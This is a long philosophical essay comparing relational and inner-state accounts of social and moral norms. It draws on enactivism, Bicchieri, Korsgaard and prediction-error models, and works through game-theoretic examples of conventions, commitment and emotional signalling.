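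This describes the meals well, but it is a weak reason to shift attention away from individuals. Audrey's searching helped to produce the first encounter, but she did nothing that anyone could reproach her for, and the assistant could have looked at her. Pescador Canales and Mojica make a similar objection, taken from the philosopher Janna van Grunsven. When one person deliberately harms another, as in rape or murder, judging what happened requires saying who was responsible. Colombetti and Torrance allow that judgments about individuals remain important. Their approach is most convincing where nobody intended the outcome, as when two colleagues gradually make each other more defensive.

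### Moral norms from the power to affect autonomy

Pescador Canales and Mojica try to explain what makes a norm moral rather than merely social. Because human beings are vulnerable and depend on one another, each of us can irrevocably change other people's autonomy, meaning their capacity to maintain and develop who they are. Helping an old man onto a bus so that he can visit his friends expands what he can do, while manipulating a partner and cutting her off from everyone else reduces what she can do. On Pescador Canales and Mojica's account, moral norms govern this power. At a minimum, we must not diminish anyone's autonomy, including our own, and ideally we should increase it.

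Pescador Canales and Mojica describe three levels at which moral norms operate. First, a person feels a pull to respond when she meets someone else. Second, as the two interact, each becomes responsible for how they affect the other. Third, the practices of a community underlie the first two levels and determine what caring for someone's autonomy involves in particular situations. Pescador Canales and Mojica include this third level because they think conduct can be right or wrong only if some criterion exists outside both the agent and the encounter, so that both participants can be mistaken. This requirement is sensible, but it means that the encounter alone does not constitute the norm.

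Pescador Canales and Mojica also want to say that a whole community can be wrong. In some places, a girl may need to undergo female genital cutting to marry and be respected. On a purely social account of norms, the practice might count as helping her to belong. They condemn it because it deprives women of bodily possibilities and of the choice of what kind of life to build. They treat care for autonomous life as a value that holds across cultures, and let communities decide only how to realise it.

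This deals with shared error but weakens the relational side of the theory, because the standard that condemns the practice doesn't depend on any exchange. It also needs a stronger argument than they provide. They reason that human beings struggle to stay alive, need to belong to communities, and must therefore take part in relationships that make them responsible for one another. Suppose this is true of a slave owner. He can satisfy his need to belong among other slave owners, and freeing his slaves would destroy his identity as a master. An argument from what sustains *his* life and identity does not give him a reason to care about theirs.

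Pescador Canales and Mojica say in a note that the problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is" does not arise for them, since they understand moral obligation as a practical skill of responding well to others. But responding well is already a normative idea, and they use it to judge whole cultures. Elsewhere they are more cautious and call it an open question how autonomous agents get from individual norms to social ones. *Who's to Blame for Injustice?* quotes the enactivist Shaun Gallagher as saying that enactivism describes how agents operate, and that an account of how they *ought* to operate must draw on something else.

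### Causes and parts

Two systems are *coupled* when the state of one affects how the other behaves. One objection, from debates about whether notebooks can be parts of a mind, is that coupling makes something a cause of thinking, not a part of it. Coffee affects how Daniel thinks, but it isn't part of his thinking. Ruth's frown may similarly change his mind through his eyes and brain, while all his thinking happens inside him. *Enactive Intersubjectivity* describes social understanding as something that "arises in the moment-to-moment interaction of two subjects", and the objector can accept this if "arises in" means only that the interaction causes it.

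Cuffari and colleagues reply to the related complaint that coupling is too weak to explain language because people can talk about things that are not in front of them. They answer that enactivists have never equated meaning with coupling. Coupling is only one element of sense-making, in which an organism regulates both itself and its relation to the world. An enactivist can extend this reply to the objection about causes. Coffee doesn't regulate anything, but Ruth and Daniel adjust to each other at the same time, and the resulting process has an organisation that neither has alone.

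But two things can affect each other without one being part of the other, as the heart and lungs do when they keep each other working. Both organs are parts of a larger system, however, and a frown can similarly be part of a conversation without being part of what Daniel privately understands. So the objection is strong against the claim that an individual's understanding extends into the interaction, but weak against the claim that some things belong to two people together. Giving is the clearest example of such a thing, since the baby's taking the toy completes the gift rather than causing it. An opponent could agree about gifts and still argue that the *norms* of giving, such as the rule against asking for the toy back, consist in what people think is required.

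### Practices that come before the encounter

The enactivists Steiner and Stewart question whether social interactions explain norms rather than the reverse. In *From autonomy to heteronomy (and back)* (2009), they contrast a view on which social life consists of interactions between autonomous individuals with one on which structural norms always define a truly social domain. If the second view is right, the two people in the corridor can have a social encounter only because they already live among norms. *Deflating Autonomy* goes further and denies that participatory sense-making applies to most human cognition. It instead emphasises how infants learn to use languages, institutions and other impersonal resources.

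*Who's to Blame for Injustice?* reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on Joseph Rouse, a philosopher of science. The article itself applies his ideas to criticize Gallagher and De Jaegher; Rouse has expressed support for enactive and related approaches. De Jaegher describes tensions between an individual's norms and those of an interaction, but on the view the article draws from Rouse, no individual has norms that are independent of social practices in this way. Ruth and Daniel had learned to work in offices, read tones of voice and meet deadlines long before they met, and how they could understand each other depended on all of it.

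Rouse argues that a norm requires something to be at stake for an agent, and that its significance can't be entirely up to that agent. Shared practices can provide such stakes. If Ruth can't finish a budget without Daniel's figures, his silence holds up her work whether or not he cares. But practices don't provide fixed rules, because the people in them keep disputing what is at stake. Shared practices explain more about norms than the corridor example does, because they give participants something to be right or wrong about.

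The article is less convincing about blame. It objects that De Jaegher treats a failure to engage with others as a failure to care, as though people could decide to be open. It argues that people can respond only to what makes sense to them, and that those who exclude others are often protecting a way of life from becoming unintelligible. This may excuse someone who can't understand another person's complaint, but not someone who understands it and finds it inconvenient. The care assistant, for example, may well have known that Audrey wanted her to look.

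The article also concludes that any definition of justice expresses only one perspective among many. A slave owner and a slave would then make sense of slavery differently, and nothing would make the owner mistaken. In the passages the article quotes, however, Rouse holds that a concept such as justice can gain authority beyond present practices as people argue about more adequate ways to live together. On this view, people who share a practice could all be mistaken about justice, but Rouse would still have to say what makes one way of living together more adequate than another.

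### Machines with nothing at stake

The enactive definitions imply that people can't have social interactions with most machines. De Jaegher and Di Paolo hold that if one participant's autonomy were destroyed, the other would be dealing with a mere tool or object. A chatbot or a delivery robot never had autonomy of this kind, because it does not continually rebuild the processes that make it up. Needing to recharge does not make a robot autonomous in this sense, because a robot with a flat battery can spend a year in a cupboard and work again when plugged in, whereas a cell without energy falls apart. So nothing is good or bad for the robot itself, and when a person talks to it, only the person makes sense of the conversation. Damiano and Dumouchel require less of an emotional agent, only that its dispositions change through interaction.

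Suppose Ruth meets a delivery robot in the corridor, and the robot is programmed to sidestep whenever something blocks its path. They could get stuck in the same dance. De Jaegher and Di Paolo would have to say that this is not a social interaction, although every step matches the human case. If they are right, the pattern of steps does not make an encounter social, and the two cases differ in what each participant is. An inner-state theorist would welcome that result.

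People can still have norms *about* machines. Pescador Canales and Mojica suggest that the objects and infrastructure around us can enrich or hinder our autonomy, and that those in charge of them are morally responsible for this. On this view, if a chatbot gradually narrowed its user's life, the user would have a complaint against the company that ran it.

The theory also does not exclude every possible machine. An artificial system that had to keep remaking itself to exist would meet De Jaegher and Di Paolo's definition of autonomy. But they also call encounters autonomous, although nothing matters to an encounter, so a machine could apparently meet the definition without anything mattering to it.

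## The case for locating norms in inner states

Inner-state theorists think that norms depend on differences like the one between a person and the delivery robot in the corridor, which could take every step a person would take but had nothing at stake. On their view, two agents who believed, wanted and felt nothing could go through all the motions of correcting each other and apologising without having a norm. The theories disagree about which states matter, and several give other people a larger role than the label "inner-state" suggests.

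### Preferences that depend on others

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, defines a social norm by what individuals know, believe and prefer. Her definition applies where people's interests conflict but they could all gain by cooperating. An office is like this if everyone does better when all messages get an answer by evening, but each person would rather leave her own replies until tomorrow. A rule is then a social norm if a large enough part of the group meets two conditions:

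1. *Contingency.* Each of these people knows that the rule exists and applies to this kind of situation.
2. *Conditional preference.* Each prefers to follow the rule in such situations on condition that
   - (a) she believes that enough people follow it (*empirical expectations*), and
   - (b) she believes that enough people expect her to follow it (*normative expectations*), or (b′) she believes that they expect her to follow it, want her to, and may reward or punish her.

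The norm exists if enough people have this conditional preference. People follow it if enough of them also have the beliefs in (a) and in either (b) or (b′), and so prefer to conform. Suppose everyone in the office would answer by evening if the others did, but each wrongly thinks the others have stopped doing so. Then the norm exists, but nobody follows it. Bicchieri also cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and expect a favour in return. They never broke the norm of returning favours, but they took care to avoid situations in which it applied.

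Bicchieri concludes that a norm is "reducible to the beliefs and desires of those involved in its practice". Other people matter in her theory mainly as the subject of someone's beliefs, which may be false. She describes women who dislike wearing a veil but wear one because each thinks the others regard it as a religious duty. The norm can exist even if none of them has told another what she thinks. On this theory, interaction may cause a norm but isn't part of what a norm is.

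The reduction is incomplete. As Bicchieri mostly uses the term "normative expectations", people who expect Daniel to reply think he has an *obligation* to do so. Her theory therefore explains norms partly by beliefs about obligations, but leaves open what an obligation is.

Southwood and Eriksson reject the condition about preferences. They argue that if all Australians secretly longed for everyone to go naked on the beach, but still thought that people mustn't and disapproved of anyone who did, there would be a norm against nudity even though people didn't prefer to follow it. Gaus (2014) defends Bicchieri in *Explaining Norms*, his review of a book of that name by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood. He thinks that a model which predicts behaviour well is valuable even if it misclassifies a few odd cases. That is a good defence of the model as a tool for prediction, but the dispute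 with relational accounts is about what makes conduct a breach, and a naked Australian would be doing something that everyone on the beach counts as wrong.

### Attitudes and shared knowledge

Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood replace preferences with normative attitudes. On their definition, a principle is a norm in a group if and only if

1. a significant proportion of the members have normative attitudes that correspond to the principle, and
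2. a significant proportion of the members know that a significant proportion have these attitudes.

The attitudes include beliefs about what people ought to do, demands on them, feelings such as resentment, and dispositions to have any of these. Psychologists look for early signs of such attitudes in young children's protests when someone breaks a rule. The four philosophers don't try to define the attitudes in non-normative terms, so they don't claim to explain how norms come to exist at all.

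Their definition requires more of other people than Bicchieri's does. Under it, there would be no norm requiring the veil if hardly anyone actually regarded wearing it as a duty, even if everyone firmly believed that the others did. People usually learn about one another's attitudes from reactions, but the definition doesn't require them to learn this way.

The four also hold that the main function of norms is to make people accountable to one another. Gaus sees nothing in their definition that does this. He says he disapproves of eating sushi but does not hold people who eat it accountable. If everyone in Ruth's office disapproved of eating sushi and knew that the others did too, Daniel's sushi lunch would annoy them all, but he would not yet owe anyone an explanation. The definition could count only attitudes that involve holding people to account, such as resentment or the belief that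 one may demand an apology. This would help, but those attitudes would be about a relation between persons.

It is also unclear why Daniel ought to do what his colleagues think he must. Valentini answers in *The Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms* that respecting people's agency includes respecting their commitments, which gives Daniel a moral reason to comply. But the principle that he should respect people's commitments does not depend on whether his colleagues are committed to it. Dietrich and Spiekermann's relational theory had the same difficulty, since it needed a principle from elsewhere to give norms authority.

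### Endorsing one's own reasons

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard locates the authority of norms in the agent. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she starts from people's ability to step back from their impulses. If Daniel feels like ignoring a message, he can ask whether this gives him a reason to ignore it. On Korsgaard's view, it does only if he can endorse acting on the impulse. What he can endorse depends on his *practical identity*, a description under which he values himself, such as being a good friend or colleague. His obligations are what that identity requires of him, and if he violates them, he stops living as someone he can value.

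Korsgaard's theory explains better than the others why an obligation matters to the person who has it, but it has more trouble showing that everyone has the same basic duties. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a member of the Mafia might identify with a code of honour and feel bound by it to kill. Korsgaard replied that the man's obligation is in a sense real, but that further reflection would lead him to give up the role. She argues that anyone who values a particular identity must also value the humanity that makes them need one. To extend this to other people's humanity, she argues that reasons are public. In her example, someone who hears their name called can't hear it as mere noise, and they have a reason to stop. So her theory begins with one person's reflection but appeals to an exchange between people to show what that person owes to others.

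### The felt "should"

People often feel that they should do what others expect, even when they have no reward or reputation to gain. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, trace this feeling to how the brain manages energy. They set aside moral obligation, such as a duty to tell a painful truth that nobody expects to hear.

Their starting point is that the brain constantly makes predictions, and that failed predictions cost energy because the brain has to process the error. Suppose that Amelia does something that Bob did not predict. He may revise his picture of her and start to behave differently. She may then fail to predict what *he* does, and pay the cost. If *b* is Amelia's behaviour and *p* is Bob's prediction of it, then, other things being equal,

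cost to Amelia ∝ |*b* − *p*|,

where "∝" means "is proportional to". Theriault and colleagues treat behaviour as a list of features, each present or absent. If Bob predicts a prompt and polite message, and Amelia sends a late and polite one, her behaviour differs from his prediction in one feature. With experience, she comes to feel uneasy *before* she does something that others don't expect. This unease is the *sense of should*, and she can have it even if nobody ever punishes her.

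The model includes other people in a way that Bicchieri's definition does not, since each person's errors depend on what the other does. *I Know I Should*, by Leibo, Levine and colleagues, summarises a symposium at which Theriault presented a later model that comes closer still to reciprocal responsiveness. In that model, an agent that wants to steer others must first let them steer it, by giving up its own goals for a while and settling into a predictable pattern with a partner.

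Predicting that someone will do something is different from demanding it. Ruth may predict that Daniel will hand in his expenses late, because he always does. If he hands them in on time, her prediction fails, but neither of them feels that he should have been late. Theriault and colleagues allow that some surprises are pleasant, so something other than the failed prediction explains which surprises Daniel feels he should avoid. They also accept that Amelia can sometimes foresee how Bob will react. If she knows exactly how he will scold her, the scolding causes no failed prediction, but she may still feel that she should have kept her word. Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021), in *The epistemic value of conformity*, likewise describe the sense of should as intrinsically fragile if its purpose is to improve people's knowledge.

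A person can also feel that they should do something when no norm requires it. Amelia may be wrong about what Bob expects, and Theriault and colleagues suggest that some socially anxious people overestimate how much their behaviour will disrupt things. Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish social pressure, which is a causal force on people, from a social norm, which is a requirement, and either can exist without the other. On this distinction, Theriault and colleagues' account of the sense of should is a theory of social pressure rather than of norms.

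### Necessary, sufficient, or a better explanation

The claim that norms depend on inner states could mean that such states are *necessary*, so that beings without attitudes, feelings or interests would have no norms. It could mean that they are *sufficient*, so that people with the right states would have a norm regardless of any interaction between them. Or it could mean that inner states *explain more* than interaction does, for example about why people conform or what is bad about breaking a norm.

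A relational account can accept that norms require inner states, but not that inner states are sufficient for them. A conversation, for example, requires people who understand the language, but their understanding alone does not make a conversation. Bicchieri presents her conditions as both necessary and sufficient for a social norm, and the definition in *Explaining Norms* has the same form. Korsgaard makes a person's endorsement the source of authority, while Theriault and colleagues mainly explain why people conform.

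Theorists can easily make inner states necessary for norms by definition. The lecture notes *Norms-like Patterns* discuss whether norms can guide people who have no normative attitudes, and report that some researchers rule this out by definition. Bicchieri allows that people often follow norms without thinking, but she treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions that may come to light only when something goes wrong. For example, a man who tells the truth out of habit may discover that he would stop if everyone else lied. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* lists several proposed mechanisms, including the reduction of prediction error, reinforcement learning and abilities that evolved specifically for acquiring norms. If different people rely on different mechanisms, no single one is necessary, even if everyone needs at least one.

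### A promise broken in secret

Ruth leaves her diary in Daniel's desk while she travels, and he promises not to read it. He reads it anyway. She never finds out, he treats her as before, and nobody protests or apologises. Daniel has still broken his promise. Nothing in their later exchanges reflects this, so the norm seems to lie in one of Daniel's inner states, such as his knowledge that he gave his word.

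This is a serious problem for the norms reconstructed from Dumouchel's theory, which consist in people's continuing reactions to each other. It is a smaller problem for theories on which a past exchange can still bind people. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that a promise exists because of the act of promising, and would exist even if neither person had any intention or expectation about it. Suppose that Daniel never meant to keep his word and Ruth has forgotten asking for it. He still breaks a promise to her when he opens the diary, although neither of them now has an attitude that requires him to leave it closed. Secrecy therefore shows that a breach can occur without anyone responding to it, but not that the norm is in Daniel's mind.

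Some inner-state theories also handle secrecy badly. Bicchieri points out that some people prefer to conform only if others might punish or reward them, and she expects these people to break norms in private while supporting them in public. On the model of Theriault and colleagues, a breach that Ruth never discovers cannot make her harder to predict. Daniel may feel uneasy out of habit, but the model gives him no reason to think his unease is correct. Korsgaard's account handles the case better because Daniel cannot hide the breach from himself. The case also does not undermine the claim that making a promise requires certain inner states, since Daniel and Ruth could not have made theirs without understanding what they were doing.

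### A lone person's standard

A retired pianist lives alone and practises for an hour every morning. Nobody knows this, and nobody would mind if she stopped. One day she gives up after twenty minutes and feels that she has let herself down.

Gaus calls a standard of this kind a *personal norm*, one that a person stays committed to even if hardly anyone else follows it or expects her to. Gavrilets and Richerson, quoted in Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, say that people who *internalise* a norm act on it for its own sake. Guilt and shame then help to enforce the norm. Theriault-Brown, in *Our brains use morality to save energy*, extends the theory of the sense of should in a similar direction, arguing that moral feelings make our behaviour predictable to ourselves as well as to others.

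The pianist is a counterexample both to the claim that every norm is relational and to the account in *Explaining Norms*. Gaus points out that the book's definition requires a significant proportion of a group to share the attitudes, and here only the pianist has them. A relational theorist could object that she learned from teachers what good practice is, but this concerns only how her standard arose.

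A relational account does better to concede the case, since it need only claim that *some* norms exist between agents. The difference between the pianist's standard and Daniel's promise supports that claim. If she decides that twenty minutes is enough, it is hard to tell whether she has broken her standard or replaced it, and nobody else has a say. But Daniel cannot release himself from his promise by deciding that the diary isn't very private. Inner states may therefore be enough for a standard that someone sets herself, but not for what she owes to others.

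Gaus mentions a person who thinks she must oppose slavery even if everyone in her society accepts it. The exchanges between people in her society don't support this norm, but her conviction doesn't make slavery wrong either. She would presumably say that slavery would still be wrong if she had grown up approving of it. She is describing a principle that holds whatever anyone thinks, and inner-state accounts have as much trouble explaining it as relational accounts do.

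### The con artist

Two people can behave in the same way when only one of them is committed, which suggests that commitment is an inner state. For example, a swindler engaged to a rich widower might keep her small promises, apologise when she is late, be indignant when he doubts her, and forgive him when he says he is sorry, while planning to disappear as soon as he signs over his house. An honest fiancée might say and do exactly the same things up to that day, so the difference between the two women is in their minds.

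"Committed" can mean determined to stay or bound by a promise, and the swindler is committed only in the second sense. She has made the same promises as the honest fiancée and owes the widower the same things, so he can complain of more than disappointment when she disappears. Dietrich and Spiekermann's baseline account lets feigned support create a norm, but they also consider stricter versions. If communication had to be *truthful*, the swindler's insincere promises would create no obligations, but they would if it only had to be *credible*, because the widower believes her. Requiring credibility gives the better result for promises, since people should not be able to avoid a duty by lying.

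The swindler's inner states do explain more than her outward conduct about what she will do once she owns the house. They also explain why she is a fraud and not someone who changed her mind. (Robots that display affection raise a related worry about deception, although they have no such plans.)

One person can be under an obligation without having the matching normative attitude, but it doesn't follow that everyone could lack such attitudes at once. The swindler can fool the widower only because other people make promises in earnest. If nobody had ever taken a promise to require anything, she would have had nothing to imitate.

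### The harmless spider

A boy is terrified of house spiders. Whenever one appears, his sister holds his hand until he calms down, and then she carries the spider outside. Nobody could respond to him more kindly, but his fear is still unfitting because the spiders are harmless.

Minner (2019), in *Bridging the Gap between Rationality, Normativity and Emotions*, discusses a similar pair of cases. Peter is afraid of a Labrador that only wants to play, and Virginia is afraid of a growling pit bull about to attack. Only Virginia's fear is fitting. Minner calls the standard it meets *intrinsic* to the emotion. He contrasts such standards with *emotion norms*, social rules about feeling, such as the rule that people should be sad at funerals. The two can conflict. Envy of a neighbour's garden may be correct by the intrinsic standard if the garden is enviable, even in a society that regards all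 envy as a vice.

The spider example is a good objection to a relational account of when fear fits, but it doesn't support an inner-state account. The boy's fear is unfitting because the spider is harmless. If he, his sister and everyone they knew believed it was deadly, his fear would be understandable but still unfitting.

Minner gives the person's beliefs a larger role, tracing unfitting emotions to false or unjustified beliefs. A case he takes from the philosophers Deonna and Teroni shows why this is a mistake. A man is overjoyed when an unreliable witness, who happens to be right, tells him that his wife is in good health. Deonna and Teroni hold that his joy is unjustified but objectively appropriate. Minner is inclined to call it unfitting because of how the man came by his belief. Deonna and Teroni's description is better, since his wife's health doesn't depend on the witness's reliability.

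Without inner states, there would still be no emotion to fit or fail to fit. Minner adds that people react emotionally only to what concerns them; for example, someone fears a threat because he values his life. A relational theorist can accept all this, give up any claim about fear of spiders, and still hold that two people partly determine what there is to be angry about between them.

### Beings to which nothing matters

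Bicchieri remarks that it is irrational to resent a faulty computer, but reasonable to resent the seller if he should have known about the fault and told us. She explains that we trusted him and he disregarded our legitimate expectations. Many people would add that the computer has nothing to lose and cannot be sorry, so an apology on its screen would not be a real one. More generally, a being that cannot suffer or care seems not to be accountable for what it does, however well it keeps up its side of an exchange.

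This argument is strongest for norms that work through guilt and blame. Testini gives the example of someone who walks into a Hindu temple without taking off his shoes. The rule depends on people recognising it, but he may rightly feel guilty, and bystanders may rightly blame him. If a cleaning robot rolled in from a muddy street, the bystanders would do better to blame whoever sent it.

A relational theorist can reply that answering for something takes the ability to understand a criticism, give reasons and act differently afterwards, none of which requires suffering. Companies are weak evidence for this, because although they owe money and break contracts without feeling anything, the people who run them and answer for them do have feelings. A better case is a woman who, after a brain injury, no longer feels guilt or distress but still understands promises and keeps them because she gave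 her word. It would be strange to say she owes nobody anything. An opponent could insist that she still *cares* about her word. But if caring means only that she keeps promises because she gave her word, a being without feelings might be able to care too.

The argument works better for what others owe to such a being. Wallace bases people's claims on their interests, and if nothing could be good or bad for a being, it is hard to see what anyone could owe it. The being might still have duties, but Brandom's reciprocal recognition would be one-sided at best, because it could acknowledge other people's claims but would have none for them to acknowledge.

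### Shared terms between people with inner lives

On a mixed view, people need certain inner capacities to have norms, but those capacities don't determine which norms they have. Ruth and Daniel must be able to understand a demand, remember what they have said and care whether they keep to it. But what Daniel owes Ruth depends on what they have said and done to each other.

The con artist case supports this view, because she and the honest fiancée have the same obligations despite their different attitudes. People can also have the same attitudes but different obligations. Suppose two pairs of colleagues believe that replies are due by midnight. The first pair agreed on midnight. The second agreed on six o'clock and wrote it down, but both colleagues have since misremembered. The two pairs now have the same attitudes, but a reply at ten is on time for the first pair and late for the second.

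An inner-state theorist could appeal to what people thought when they made an agreement. This accounts for the forgetful colleagues but not for the swindler, who never intended to keep her promises. The theorist could appeal instead to the widower's belief that she had made them. But her obligation depends on the promise itself, since she would have owed him nothing if he had formed the same belief after dreaming that she proposed.

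The mixed view fits promises better than customs. If everyone in France came to believe that strangers should call each other *tu*, and that this had always been the rule, someone who did so would not be breaking a rule, whatever earlier generations had communicated. Dietrich and Spiekermann could say that the old norm had lapsed because nobody had reaffirmed it, but people's present attitudes explain the change at least as well. An inner-state account is therefore more plausible for customs than for promises.

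Michael, Tummolini and others, whose research Leibo and colleagues also summarise, describe a psychological process that combines the two elements. When two people cook or assemble furniture together, each has to adapt to what he expects the other to do. This makes their expectations apparent, and each becomes motivated not to disappoint the other. The motive is an individual's, but its content comes from the joint task. Michael, Tummolini and their colleagues suggest that this sense of commitment is a basis for social norms. It could explain why José keeps walking with Marta when he would rather go home, though wanting not to disappoint her is different from owing her the walk.

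The mixed view does not remove the circularity that troubled Brandom, because it starts with people who can already understand a demand.

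## Games, simulations and groups of artificial agents

The mixed view starts with people who already understand demands. Game theorists assume less, since their agents have beliefs about what others will do and preferences of their own, but need no idea of obligation. If such agents could make norms between them, a relational account could explain norms without circularity. Researchers can also simulate agents of this kind and see what norms, if any, they form.

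### Conventions as solutions to coordination problems

Ruth is on the phone to Daniel when the line goes dead. If both ring back, they hear the engaged tone, and if both wait, the conversation is over. Each would prefer the other to ring, but would rather ring than not talk at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives payoffs for this case (Ruth's come first):

| | Daniel rings back | Daniel waits |
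|---|---|---|
| Ruth rings back | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Ruth waits | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If a phone call between two colleagues is cut off and one rings back while the other waits, neither could do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call such a combination of choices a *Nash equilibrium*. There are two here, because either person could be the one who rings, and the whole office might settle on one by having the original caller ring back.

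That practice could be a convention in David Lewis's sense, since people would follow it and expect others to, and an alternative, such as having the person who received the call ring back, would have worked as well. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis also required people to have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. All this must be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

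Lewis did not include obligation in his definition of convention, but he thought that conventions tend to become norms. He held that, other things being equal, people ought to do what answers both to their own preferences and to other people's. Suppose Daniel wants to talk to Ruth and knows that she expects him to ring and wants him to. If he doesn't ring, Ruth will probably reproach him, because he has acted against both his own preferences and hers.

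Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, since people could follow a convention without treating it as a norm, as the friends at Imelda's Inn do. Lewis's argument also relies on a principle about respecting preferences, and the office did not create that principle by phoning. The argument does explain one kind of error without presupposing a norm between Ruth and Daniel. If Daniel forgets to ring, he has failed to get something he wanted. If he has lost interest in the conversation, he has made no such mistake, but Ruth may still think he owed her a call.

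A whole population can follow a convention that serves it badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes two conventions at traffic lights. In some cities, drivers rush through yellow lights and pause before setting off on green. In others, they slow down at yellow and set off at once on green. Both conventions are stable, because a driver who departs from the local one risks a collision. The second lets more cars turn at each change of the lights, but the first is more common. Drivers in cities with the first convention would all be better off with the second, but they aren't mistaken about what their own convention requires.

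### Emotions that tie people's hands

Sometimes a person does better by giving up one of their own options. Suppose two poachers plan to kill an antelope. One will chase it towards the other, who will shoot it, load it onto a truck and share the money. The second could drive away with the antelope, and the first could not realistically go to the police. If the first poacher fits the truck with an alarm that only he can switch off, the second's promise to share becomes believable. The second poacher should welcome the alarm, because the first would not agree to hunt without it.

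The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can serve the same purpose as the alarm. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling's work on threats and promises. A house seller who is too angry to accept a low offer, even if it means losing the sale, may get a better price than a calm one. On Frank's theory, natural selection shaped love, sympathy, jealousy and rage partly because they commit people in this way. The emotion is useful only if others can see it, just as the alarm is useful only if the poacher knows about it. In *The Strategic Role of the Emotions* (1993), Frank describes his theory as individualistic in method, though he uses it to explain why people often put a group's interests before their own.

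Ross and Dumouchel accept that emotions can commit people, but reject Frank's explanation. Frank holds that emotions keep people to their word reliably enough to sustain cooperation even in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Ross and Dumouchel argue that this commits him to the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of *constrained maximisation*, that rational agents can refrain from taking their best option. They agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore that games played this way make no consistent mathematical sense. They hold that emotions are social signals that depend on cultural conventions and can work as commitment devices in *assurance games* but not in prisoner's dilemmas.

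### What a smile can change

Suppose Ruth and Daniel must each decide, without seeing what the other does, whether to spend the week on their joint report or on their own work. Working on the report is cooperating, and doing their own work is defecting. The numbers below are Ruth's payoffs, and Daniel's are the same with the roles reversed.

| What they do | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
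| Both cooperate | 4 | 3 |
| Ruth cooperates, Daniel defects | 0 | 0 |
| Ruth defects, Daniel cooperates | 3 | 4 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability, in Ruth's opinion, that Daniel will cooperate. In the assurance game, her expected payoffs are

cooperate: 4*p*
defect: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

Cooperating is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or when *p* is greater than two-thirds. If Ruth thinks Daniel is as likely to defect as not (*p* = 0.5), cooperating is worth 2 to her and defecting is worth 2.5, so she does her own work. If his obvious enthusiasm raises *p* to 0.8, cooperating is worth 3.2 and defecting 2.8, so she works on the report.

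In the prisoner's dilemma, her expected payoffs are

cooperate: 3*p*
defect: 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*.

Ruth gets exactly 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever *p* is. Even if Daniel's enthusiasm convinced her that he was certain to cooperate, she would get 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

Ross and Dumouchel are therefore right that a signal can support cooperation in one game and not in the other. But Ruth also needs a reason to believe the signal. In this assurance game, Daniel gets 3 if he defects while she works on the report, but only 2 if they both defect, so he has a motive to fake enthusiasm even if he plans to do his own work. A standard version of the assurance game doesn't have this problem. Two hunters get 2 each if both hunt a stag, while anyone who hunts hares gets 1 regardless of what the other does, so a hare hunter gains nothing by persuading the other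 to hunt the stag.

Frank could reply that emotions also change the payoffs. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, Ruth would feel guilty about letting Daniel do the report alone, and that the guilt is as bad for her as losing 2 points. She then gets 2 instead of 4 for defecting while he cooperates. Cooperating is now better for her when 3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is more than one-half. If Daniel would feel the same guilt, they are in an assurance game, and each can use signs of the other's conscience to decide whether to cooperate.

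*Assuring Cooperation* (2010) claims more generally that, in the real world, all the standard solutions to prisoner's dilemmas lead to assurance games, where coordinating is still difficult. So the disagreement with Frank is partly about which payoffs to count. Frank can say that guilt sustains cooperation when the monetary payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, while Ross and Dumouchel can say that Ruth is no longer in one once we count everything she cares about.

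They also claim that we can understand how emotions work as commitment devices only if we give up the idea that emotions are inner states. The arithmetic does not support this, because the calculation would be the same if Ruth's guilt were an entirely private penalty that her face revealed to Daniel.

Reed and DeScioli report an experiment in which people talked before playing a prisoner's dilemma for money. They coded the players' expressions from video. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, but players who received smiles were not reliably more likely to. Reed and DeScioli suggest that the recipients either didn't trust the smiles or saw a chance to take advantage of them. We would expect people who cared only about the money to take advantage. Some other experiments did find that smiles made recipients more cooperative, as we would expect if the recipients also cared about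 fairness.

### Settling which game to play

Ruth and Daniel might not know which of the two games they are in. People have to coordinate on which game to play before they can coordinate within it, and choosing between games is itself a game with more than one equilibrium. Ross and Dumouchel call this problem *game determination* and think that emotions help with it.

For example, Ruth and Daniel could discuss next year's budget as partners who tell each other what they need, or as rivals who each ask for more than they expect to get. If Ruth is frank while Daniel exaggerates, she gets too little money. They can work as partners if both expect to, but neither can safely be frank if both expect a contest. A warm greeting or a hard look at the start of the meeting can determine whether they act as partners or rivals.

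This is Dumouchel's affective coordination in the language of games. Asking for twice what you need is an ordinary tactic between rivals but a betrayal between partners. If the opening exchange settles which game Ruth and Daniel are playing, it also settles which conduct counts as a breach, which the payoffs alone don't show. Interaction can shape what people owe each other in this way. But the exchange doesn't explain why partners should be frank in the first place, because Ruth and Daniel learned what partnership involves long before the meeting.

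According to an earlier paper on the same theme, *Emotions, Signalling and Strategic Coordination* (2001), the emotions that people recognise form a conventional signalling system, useful in bargaining for showing how much somebody wants something. Reed and DeScioli tested such a signal in an online experiment. One player proposed how to split a dollar, and the other could accept or reject the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. Before making the offer, the proposer saw a demand and a short video of an actress presented as the other player. When she demanded 70%, proposers offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded 50%, her expression made no difference, presumably because proposers already believed she would reject less than half.

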